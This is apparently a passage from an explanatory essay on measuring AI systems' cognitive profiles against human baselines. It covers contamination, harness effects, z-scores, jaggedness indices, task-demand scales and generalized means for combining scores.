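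These scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. Even in 2024, the weakest area was changing fast. On a test of balancing scales with shapes of different weights, Claude 3 Opus scored at the 0.1th percentile and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the 50th. Both were poor at fitting shapes together, and that kind of weakness lasted longer. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues still gave GPT-5 no points for visual reasoning, which they test with tasks such as mental rotation and folding.

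### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues object to giving human psychological tests to AI and interpreting the results as human traits. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Psychologists choose a test's items and estimate its loadings from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model does not belong to that population, so the loadings may not hold for it. The SAT, which was designed for older adolescents, would likewise be a poor test of young children. The trait the test measures may also have no counterpart in the model, because psychologists derived it from the behavior of people, who have bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues argue that the model's score has no established meaning until somebody has checked both points.

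The main example is personality. Questionnaires for the Big Five personality traits ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and in one reference sample the human averages were between 2.89 and 3.66. Some statements are reverse-scored, so agreement counts against the trait and a 4 becomes a 2. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything, regardless of the question, averages 3, which is fairly typical for a person. Matching the human average is therefore weak evidence that a model has a human trait, since giving the same answer to every question can produce the match.

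They also warn that human tests can give people false confidence in a system. Language models made headlines by taking the bar exam, and a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. The incident shows how little passing the exam guarantees about legal work, although it does not show that the exam results misled those lawyers.

The personality example applies only partly to cognitive profiles, because ability tests have right answers and a model that gives the same answer to everything will fail them. A more general reply is to claim only that a system did better on certain tasks than a certain share of adults. This claim about performance can be true whether or not the model has anything like human working memory. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be valuable. They may not disagree much with the researchers who use human tests,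 since Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both their paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

Tests made specifically for AI would have problems too. They could not establish whether a machine matches people unless people also took them. Calibrating them would also require a population of models, and it is unclear what that population is. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models but many were versions of a few originals.

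Still, claiming less makes a profile less useful, because hardly anyone wants one just to learn how a system did on the tasks in it. People expect a system with a high working memory score to cope with other work that requires working memory, and this expectation depends on the validity that Sühr and colleagues find missing. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to an AI system's performance in the real world.

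A profile compares a model's scores with human scores, so it depends on the scores themselves. It therefore doesn't help much that benchmarks often rank models reliably, which Sühr and colleagues accept for models with the same training data. When researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, the ranking of the models stayed the same but their accuracy changed. The objection counts heavily against treating a working memory score of 150 as evidence of exceptional memory. It is much weaker against new tasks for both people and machines, provided that somebody checks what the scores predict.

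### Datasets and task descriptions

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt many tasks from human test batteries but do not supply an automated test. They describe each task, give a few examples and leave the grading to a person. For long-term memory, one example is to ask the system for the name of someone it met the day before. When they name a dataset, they usually treat a good result on it as necessary but not sufficient, because a fixed set of questions rarely covers an ability completely.

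A task description stays useful longer than a dataset. When models approach the maximum score on one set of questions, the evaluator can switch to a better set without redefining the task. Developers also can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet. But two people may grade the same system differently. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. They also concede that some of their descriptions are more precise than others. If different people grade two systems, a difference of a few points between the totals may come from the graders.

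A fixed dataset lets evaluators repeat each other's work much more exactly, but it may contain choices that few users notice. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. A simple average over all questions therefore counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry, though law is not obviously a better sign of general intelligence.

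### The DeepMind requirements

Burnell and colleagues propose new tasks and set five requirements for them. Each task should target a specific ability. The questions should be private, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in how difficult people find them and come in several structures and formats.

The questions should be private to prevent contamination, which occurs when test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. A contaminated model can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, so a test of reasoning ends up measuring memory. Contamination can be deliberate, but it can also happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the internet, where public benchmarks are available. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions, or ask similar ones, and check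 whether the score drops. A drop shows that the original score overstated the model's ability, but it does not prove contamination, since models can be sensitive to small changes in wording for other reasons.

One disadvantage of private questions is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Researchers have found errors in the questions and answer keys of public benchmarks, and there is no reason to expect private ones to have fewer. This is a good argument for an independent audit of the private questions.

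Testing an ability in several formats makes it less likely that a score depends on the form of the questions. On MMLU, just changing the order of the answer options can lower a model's accuracy. If a system does well on multiple-choice questions about a text but badly when it has to write its own answers, the evaluator knows that the format contributed to the better result. But using several formats can conflict with the requirement to target one ability. A video version of a memory test also tests vision, so a system with poor vision will score badly even if its memory is good.

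Easy tasks belong in the set because AI systems sometimes fail at things that people find simple. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a separate benchmark for such failures, Humanity's First Exam. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

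DeepMind looked for new tests for five of the ten faculties through a public competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues invited entries on learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each of the five tracks and four grand prizes of $25,000.

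Entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to submit tests, which they could try out on leading models. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by an entrant in the executive functions track, explains the premise that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched a pattern from its training data. A month is a short time to design a test that separates recall from reasoning, let alone give it to a representative sample of adults. DeepMind planned to announce the results on June 1. No list of winners has turned up, though one may exist, so it is unclear whether the competition filled any of the gaps.

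### The model or the whole system

An AI product includes both a model and the software around it, called the harness, which may give the model instructions, a search engine and notes from earlier sessions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often do not disclose how the parts work, and an evaluator may be unable to separate them. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain, too, has many connected parts with different functions.

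Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the same model appears more intelligent with a better harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, questions about historical events no longer test its memory. They would decide on tool use test by test, and give human participants the same tools as the system. This makes the comparison fair, but when both sides can search, the test compares their skill at searching.

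A product's settings can also affect its scores. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which the product chooses between a quick answer and longer reasoning. They note that GPT-5 often takes a long time in its "thinking" mode. An evaluator could get a better profile by selecting the thinking mode for mathematics and a faster one for the speed tests, but that would credit the system with the evaluator's own choices.

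### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of tools because of what they call capability contortions, in which a system uses its strengths to make up for a missing ability. For example, a system may use a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of lasting memory. An assistant that stores nothing can still appear to remember a project if the harness puts the project's whole history into its input each time.

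This takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process a great deal of text to answer even a small question. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that it can overload the model's attention and fails for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights (the numbers a developer sets by training) to incorporate new experience.

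Their other example is using search in place of recall. In retrieval-augmented generation, the harness finds relevant documents and adds them to the input before the model answers. This can reduce hallucination, but they argue that it hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall the facts it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. To keep such workarounds from affecting the score, they don't allow external tools in the tests of long-term memory, which is partly why GPT-5 got zero for storage.

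One can object that a workaround counts as an ability if it works. Engineers keep notebooks, and we don't usually consider them less capable for it. Burnell and colleagues include tool use among the abilities in their taxonomy. They also note that the mechanisms of human memory may be irrelevant to AI, and would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

It is also hard to say which methods count as workarounds. A reasoning model that works through a problem in writing uses its skill with text to make up for limits on what it can work out at once, yet Hendrycks and colleagues allowed this when they tested GPT-5 in Auto mode. Cost can't be the criterion either, because a memory system can be expensive and still count as memory.

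The objection is a good reason not to exclude workarounds by definition, but it does not address the claim that they break down over longer periods, which can be tested. An evaluator could correct an assistant's mistake, fill the next three weeks with other work, and check whether the assistant still applies the correction without a reminder. If it does, a profile of the whole system should credit it with that ability, however the harness works. If it doesn't, the workaround is not good enough, and the profile will record the weakness without a special rule about tools.

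Where possible, the evaluator should test the system both with and without the workaround. For example, a system might score 0 for memory storage on its own and 6 with a file of notes. A customer who will use the system with the notes needs the score of 6, while a developer who wants to know what the model still lacks needs the score of 0. The difference between the scores shows how much the system's performance depends on the notes.

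### How a harness could change a score

An imaginary case shows why the choice of harness matters. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the abstract puzzle series, puts a system in game-like environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. Suppose a model scores 60 percent with a standard harness, which evaluators use for every developer's models, and 98 percent with a harness that uses context-management features the model's own developer designed. The model is the same both times, so the 38-point difference can't reflect progress between model versions.

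Context management controls what stays in a model's input during a long task. The 60 percent figure would be better for comparing models, because a developer's own features could favor its own model. The 98 percent figure would be more relevant to a customer whose product includes those features.

It is less clear which score belongs in a cognitive profile. An evaluator would normally count these puzzles under reasoning, but nearly all the shortfall disappears when the harness manages the model's context differently. The lower score may therefore have more to do with keeping track of earlier moves than with working out the rules. If so, entering 60 percent under reasoning would put the weakness in the wrong dimension.

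The standard harness is also not necessarily the fairer one for a comparison with people. A person playing through one of these environments can remember earlier moves without help from the organizers. Testers have to decide whether an AI system must do this within the model or may rely on the software around it, which is the same question as whether to count notes and long contexts as memory.

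## Expressing machine and human results on one scale

The tests produce results in different units, such as problems solved on one test and seconds taken on another. Converting them all to percentages doesn't make them comparable, even though the numbers look alike.

Suppose a system scores 70 percent on both AIME 2025, a contest of 15 hard mathematics problems for American high school students, and ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the abstract puzzle series. In the human results that Morris and colleagues use, contestants solve an average of 6.24 AIME problems, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and people solve an average of 64.2 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. If both sets of human scores follow a normal distribution, the system does better than about 89 percent of the mathematics contestants but only about 60 percent of the people who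 tried the puzzles.

A percentage score on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the system's ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that 70 percent on logical reasoning benchmarks need not mean more ability than 50 percent on metacognition benchmarks, or even on different logical reasoning benchmarks. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same research, one model can score above 90 percent on easy reasoning tests and below 15 percent on demanding ones.

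Researchers have proposed four scales that might work better: the percentage of a mastery standard, the percentile in a human sample, the z-score, and the level of difficulty a system can handle.

### Percentage of a mastery standard

In the AGI score, a system earns points on each dimension by meeting fixed standards, much as a candidate passes a driving test regardless of how the others drive.

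Equal scores can reflect very different abilities. GPT-5 got 7 for reasoning because it was weak at induction and failed the small part on adaptation. A system could also get 7 for vision, with 4 points for perception, 3 for generating images and video, and none for visual reasoning or spatial scanning. Such a system could describe a video clip and draw a diagram of photosynthesis, but it couldn't tell which of several shapes was a rotated copy of another or find its way through a maze.

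The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree alone would not make someone well educated in this sense. Many graduates would presumably score below 100. A mastery score doesn't show how common it is among adults, so a 7 could be typical on one dimension and rare on another. An evaluator would have to give the tests to people to find out.

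### Percentile in a human sample

Burnell and colleagues propose doing that. The evaluator calculates one score per faculty for each person in the sample and for the system. The system's percentile on a faculty is then

P = 100 × (number of people it outperforms) / (number of people in the sample)

The simplest way to get a faculty score is to combine the results of its tasks directly. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory could give more robust scores. Its statistical models use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together.

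A percentile is easy to interpret and means the same thing for every faculty. A system at the 70th percentile in both reasoning and vision outperforms 70 percent of the sample on each. But a percentile gives only a rank, so it doesn't show how much scores differ. On a test of naming common objects in photographs, for example, nearly everyone might score between 98 and 100 percent. A system that scores 97 percent might then be at the 3rd percentile, although it would be almost as useful as a typical person. On a test where people differ widely, a system at the 3rd percentile might hardly be able to do the task at all.

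Burnell and colleagues describe three kinds of profile. A system below the median on any of the ten faculties probably struggles in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten, which few people would be, probably performs well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. They considered using the best score in the sample instead of the 99th percentile, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

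### z-scores and clipping

Morris and colleagues use the distance from the human average, measured in human standard deviations. If x is the model's score on a task, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, the clipped z-score is

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

C limits z-scores in both directions. If C is 3, for example, any z-score above 3 counts as 3 and any below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, a single result far above the human range could dominate any calculation based on the profile. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at a human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1).

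They work through an example with two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human SD | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

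In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model ranks in the top 3 percent of people in mathematics and the bottom 16 percent on the puzzles.

However, the two human groups differ greatly. AIME contestants qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues call them experts. The puzzle results come from ordinary adults. A z-score of 1.99 therefore means that Gemini 2.5 Pro is far ahead of most young people with a talent for mathematics, while −1.02 means that it is behind the average adult. If both results were measured against ordinary adults, the AIME z-score would be higher and the gap between the two would be wider.

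If ordinary adults took the AIME and solved half a problem on average, with a standard deviation of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be 12.7 standard deviations above the average. The adult figures are invented, but not absurd for such a hard contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would both have a clipped score of 3, so the profile would not show the improvement in mathematics between them.

### The jaggedness index

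The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the model's average z-score. J ranges from 0 for a perfectly smooth model to at most C.

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so the newer model is both better and more even on these tests. Morris and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks. Using the invented results for ordinary adults instead would change the values of J, but it would still fall, from 2.01 to 1.26.

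A lower index is not always an improvement. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been only as good at mathematics as the average contestant, its z-scores would have been 0 and −1.02, and its index 0.51. Its profile would have been much smoother, but only because it had lost its main strength. Morris and colleagues report the average alongside the index, which guards against mistaking such a loss for an improvement.

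The index also can't distinguish one severe gap from general unevenness. A model with z-scores of 3 on nine tasks and −3 on the tenth has an index of 1.8. So does a model with 1.8 on five tasks and −1.8 on the other five.

### Which people to compare with

The proposals define the human standard differently. Hendrycks and colleagues base theirs on a description of a well-educated adult, not on a sample of people. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high school degree. They want a wide range of people, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire through schooling.

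*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of this group, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. An "emerging" system ranks below all these levels and is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

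The choice of comparison group matters most for skills that few people have. For example, a system that can write short, simple programs might be at the 90th percentile of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, because most of them can't program. Among people who program, the same system might be at the 10th percentile and therefore only "emerging". Both results would be correct, and a headline could report either.

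A representative sample is a more natural choice than skilled adults for judging whether a system has the general abilities of a person. The same people can take all the tests, so each has a profile to compare with the machine's. Groups of skilled adults change from one dimension to the next, because strong writers are not necessarily strong mathematicians. A system that reached the median of every group would be better all round than most people in any of them.

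Experts are the better comparison when the question is about a particular job or danger. Morris and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity. Knowing that a system writes better code than the average adult does not help us judge whether it could break into a well-defended network.

Whichever group an evaluator chooses, poor data on it can distort every model's z-score, because the calculation uses the group's average and standard deviation. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 studies with human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected and reported them. If a baseline consists of 25 people, its average has a standard error of a fifth of a standard deviation, so chance could easily shift every model's z-score by 0.2 in the same direction. A larger sample reduces this error, but it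 doesn't correct the bias that arises if the participants were unusually able or had little reason to try.

### Task-demand scales

Zhou and colleagues start from the tasks instead of the people. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, each of which runs from 0, for a task that doesn't require the ability, to "5 or above". Each rubric describes every level in words and gives three examples of it.

Eleven of the scales concern abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and verbal expression, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, measure things that can make a task harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have already appeared in textbooks or online. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. For example, getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it requires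 no more skill with numbers. The researchers also record how hard each answer is to guess.

One example is a well-known test of false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, the researchers had five people rate a sample. The five agreed with one another at 0.83 on average, on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus at 0.86 on average. The human raters and the model therefore applied the rubrics in much the same way, though they could still be wrong in the same way about what makes a task hard for a machine.

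The researchers then estimate a model's ability on one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions that don't demand a higher level of anything else. Otherwise, a model might fail a question about simple biology because of the difficult logic in it, and the failure would count against its knowledge. They calculate the share of questions the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

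P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the ability. When d equals a, the chance of success is 50 percent. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right. If k is 1, it gets about 73 percent right at level 3 and 27 percent at level 5, so the same ability can produce either score, depending on the demand of the test's questions.

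Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 percent of about 3,800 questions correctly. Including the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would have lowered its accuracy to below 40 percent, but its ability score would still have been 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change that score either, though it could change the factors in a factor analysis.

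The result still doesn't compare the model with people. The study tested only 15 language models, so a reader can't tell from an ability of 4.3 whether a typical adult would score 2 or 5. An evaluator could find out by giving the questions to a human sample and fitting the same curves. The scales also leave out some of the dimensions in the AGI score. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very insightful for AI, and the first version of the scales covers only text. None of the 18 scales would reveal GPT-5's inability to store long-term memories.

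### How well the demand scales predict results

If the demand ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a program that estimates the model's chance of success on a question from its 18 demand levels and its guessability. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model they trained on the full text of the questions.

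The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that the assessor predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question that the model got right than for a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
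| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand levels have no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, except that their assessor trains in 4 seconds instead of 300 hours. They do have an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word summary is no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that carries over from one test to another, as people want an ability score to do.

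The predictions got worse for the strongest models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 got 84 percent right overall. This shortage would be worse for later models.

Good predictions don't establish that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predict about as well as the full set. They also expected atypicality, volume and guessability to account for an important part of the predictability, though none of these is a cognitive ability. This matters for interpreting each score in a profile, but not for forecasting failures.

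Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a later edition under the same title in *Nature* in April. In the supplement, they also use two other models as raters, and they compare their scales with other taxonomies, including Bloom's classification of educational goals. Microsoft describes the published method as predicting performance with about 88 percent accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 preprint, however, the figures for these two models are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not percentages of correct predictions. An assessor that predicted success on every question would be right 84 percent of the time for o1, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

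*Scales++* (2025), a paper by other researchers, uses the ratings on 16 of the dimensions to select smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper.

### Ceilings and tasks no human can do

A test's maximum score limits a model's z-score. A perfect score on the AIME gives (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives only 1.57, because people do better on it and their scores vary more. A model with perfect scores on both tests would therefore seem better at mathematics than at puzzles, with a jaggedness index of 0.47. Neither test can produce a z-score beyond 3 in either direction, so the clipping in the worked example never has an effect.

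The puzzle scores also can't follow a normal distribution exactly, because about 6 percent of people would then score above 100 percent. An evaluator who has the individual human scores should count how many people scored below the model instead of converting its z-score into a percentile.

Other limits come from the scales themselves.

| Scale | Human data it requires | What happens above the human range |
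|---|---|---|
| Mastery standard | None, beyond choosing the standard | The score stays at 10 out of 10 |
| Percentile | Every person's score | The score stays at 100 |
| Clipped z-score | Average and standard deviation | The score stays at C |
| Demand level | None | The score can keep rising if harder questions exist |

An upper limit on scores does no harm when deciding whether a system has every ability that people have, because extraordinary arithmetic doesn't make up for a lack of memory. It is a serious drawback for safety. Morris and colleagues want profiles to reveal sudden gains in dangerous skills, but a system that went from 4 to 40 standard deviations above the average would keep a clipped score of 3. They also mention a scale based on the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's scores from the median. This scale keeps a few exceptional people from distorting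 the unit, but a machine's score could still be extreme. The simplest precaution is to report the unclipped result as well.

Tasks that nobody can do cause a different problem. If every person scores zero, the standard deviation is also zero and the z-score is undefined. The percentile still works, but any success puts a system at 100. Tasks that almost everyone can do are nearly as awkward. Suppose 99 percent of people remember a conversation from the day before. A system that remembers it gets a z-score of 0.1, while a system that forgets it gets about −10, or −3 after clipping. A low score is reasonable for a system without memory, but how low it is depends on how many people out of a hundred happened to forget.

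The demand scales can in principle extend past human ability. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for questions rated "5 or above", which would divide them into levels from 5 to 10 and leave the older ratings unchanged. Someone would still have to judge the demands of tasks that no person can do. For now, ability scores above 5 are extrapolated. The best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5, so the data don't show at what level their success rates would drop. The researchers make the fitted curves fall by adding an artificial point at level 20 with no chance of success. This point carries half the total weight in the fit.

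### Whether the steps are equal

On a thermometer, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as that between 20 and 30. Scales for cognitive abilities may not have this property, and percentiles don't. If the underlying scores are normally distributed, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 0.25 standard deviations, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 1.1.

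z-scores avoid this distortion, but they inherit the steps of the test. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the z-score rose by 0.30 in mathematics and by 1.49 on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning improved more. But the newer model also had much less room to improve in mathematics. The number of AIME problems it missed fell from 1.80 to 0.75, a reduction of 58 percent. The share of puzzles it missed fell from 59 to 25 percent, which is also a reduction of 58 percent. By this measure the two abilities improved equally, and the fall in the jaggedness index reflects the choice of unit.

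Neither measure is the correct one. The last few problems on a test may be much harder than the others. Solving one of them is then a bigger improvement than solving an easy one, but both add the same amount to the score.

Zhou and colleagues make the strongest claim, describing their scales as ratio scales, on which an ability of 4 would be twice an ability of 2. Their predictive results don't test this. The assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split cases only by whether a demand is above or below some level. If the researchers had renamed level 4 as level 8 and level 5 as level 20, the trees could have made the same predictions. The results therefore support the order of the levels but not the distances between them. They also don't establish that level 3 in reasoning is as demanding as level 3 in social understanding.

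An evaluator needs only the order of scores, not the distances between them, to say that a system is above the human median in reasoning and below it in vision. Adding the two results, or letting a gain in one offset a loss in the other, requires a unit that has the same value on both scales.

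## Combining the dimensions into one number

A system that scores 100 on nine dimensions and 0 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90. Someone who saw only that figure would probably picture a system slightly worse than an educated adult at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly write that a system with an AGI score of 90 but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They provide the total for convenience, but warn that it could mislead and recommend reporting the profile as well.

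An evaluator who adds scores together makes two assumptions, which *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) calls commensurability and compensability. Scores are commensurable if a point stands for the same amount of improvement on every dimension, which none of the scales in use guarantees. They are compensable if a gain on one dimension may make up for a failure on another. Scores can be commensurable without being compensable. For example, water and gasoline can both be measured in gallons, but filling a car's windshield washer tank doesn't make up for an empty fuel tank.

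Whether a high score on one dimension should be allowed to offset a low score on another depends on what the combined number is for. In the paper's example, a law firm wants an AI assistant to research termination clauses and notice periods. Good results on termination clauses don't help a client who asked about notice periods. If the firm only wanted a rough description of how much the assistant can do, an average of the two scores would be harmless.

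### Compensatory rules

The AGI score is purely compensatory, because a point counts the same on every dimension. Each dimension is worth at most 10 points, which limits compensation near the top of the scale. A system with a total of 95 out of 100 must have at least 5 on every dimension, while a system with 90 or less could have zero on any one of them.

Newer proposals still use arithmetic means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of several cognitive domains, averages them, and then averages the result with a score for sensing and movement. A language model that covered every cognitive domain but had no senses or body would get 0.5, the same score as a robot with perfect senses and movement that scored 0 in every cognitive domain.

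CHC theory supplies a list of dimensions that an AI developer can't revise to suit a product, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the evaluator still chooses the weights and the rule for combining the scores. Burnell and colleagues don't need a rule for combining scores across faculties because they publish no total, but they still have to choose one for combining scores within each faculty.

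### The generalized mean

The generalized mean is a family of averages that differ in how much compensation they allow. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

M_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score.

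| p | Name | Scores of 50 and 50 | Scores of 90 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

An even profile has the same mean whatever the exponent, while an uneven one loses more as p falls.

The exponent also sets an exchange rate between dimensions. For small changes, one extra point on dimension i is worth

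(sⱼ / sᵢ)^(1 − p)

points on dimension j. With scores of 90 and 10, a point on the weaker dimension is worth 1 point on the stronger at p = 1, 9 points at p = 0, and 81 at p = −1. Even the harmonic mean therefore allows some compensation, at a steep price. Only the lowest score allows none.

Geometric and harmonic means need scores that are never negative and that have a meaningful zero. z-scores meet neither requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles have no geometric mean, because their product is negative. Adding a constant to make both scores positive would produce a mean that depends on the constant chosen. An evaluator who wants to use these means has to choose a scale that meets both requirements first.

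### Fourati's AUC

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean in the AGI score because it lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. He wants a measure of what he calls coherent sufficiency, meaning consistently high competence on every essential dimension. Rather than settle on one exponent, he calculates the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

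AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, with p running from −1 to 1

AUC is the area under the curve of M_p plotted against p. It is unrelated to the AUROC of the demand scales. Fourati thinks the strict exponents are too harsh, since they reduce the score for real but uneven progress to almost nothing, and the lenient ones are too generous. His results, in percent, are as follows.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | AUC |
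|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

He used an earlier edition of the scores, which gave GPT-5 one more point for working memory and a total of 58. The current profile totals 57 and has an AUC of 23.

One of Fourati's two main arguments for penalizing imbalance is that human abilities depend on each other, as the positive correlations between tests show. But those correlations don't show that a weakness in one ability cancels a strength in another, and psychologists still calculate IQ by adding scores. Research on particular pairs of abilities is better evidence for his argument, because it shows that limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning.

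The other argument comes from engineering, where the weakest part of a complex system can limit the whole. Whether it does depends on the part, since a car needs fuel to move but doesn't need a radio. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a missing ability doesn't necessarily lower the scores on other dimensions. It does limit the system on tasks that require both abilities, such as a mathematical project that lasts several weeks. How much a zero should lower the combined score therefore depends on how many tasks need the missing ability, which can't be determined from an exponent.

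Averaging over exponents doesn't avoid the choice either, because the evaluator still has to pick the range. GPT-5's AUC is 23 for p from −1 to 1, but it would have been 45 for a range from 0 to 1 and 12 for a range from −3 to 1. Including negative exponents lowers the score because the curve averages only about 1 between p = −1 and p = 0.

### The value in place of a zero

If any score is 0, the geometric mean is 0 however good the others are. Every system with a zero would then tie for last place, including both GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with 0.000001, on a scale from 0 to 1. He describes this value as a safeguard for the calculation and suggests thinking of it as the least competence a test could detect.

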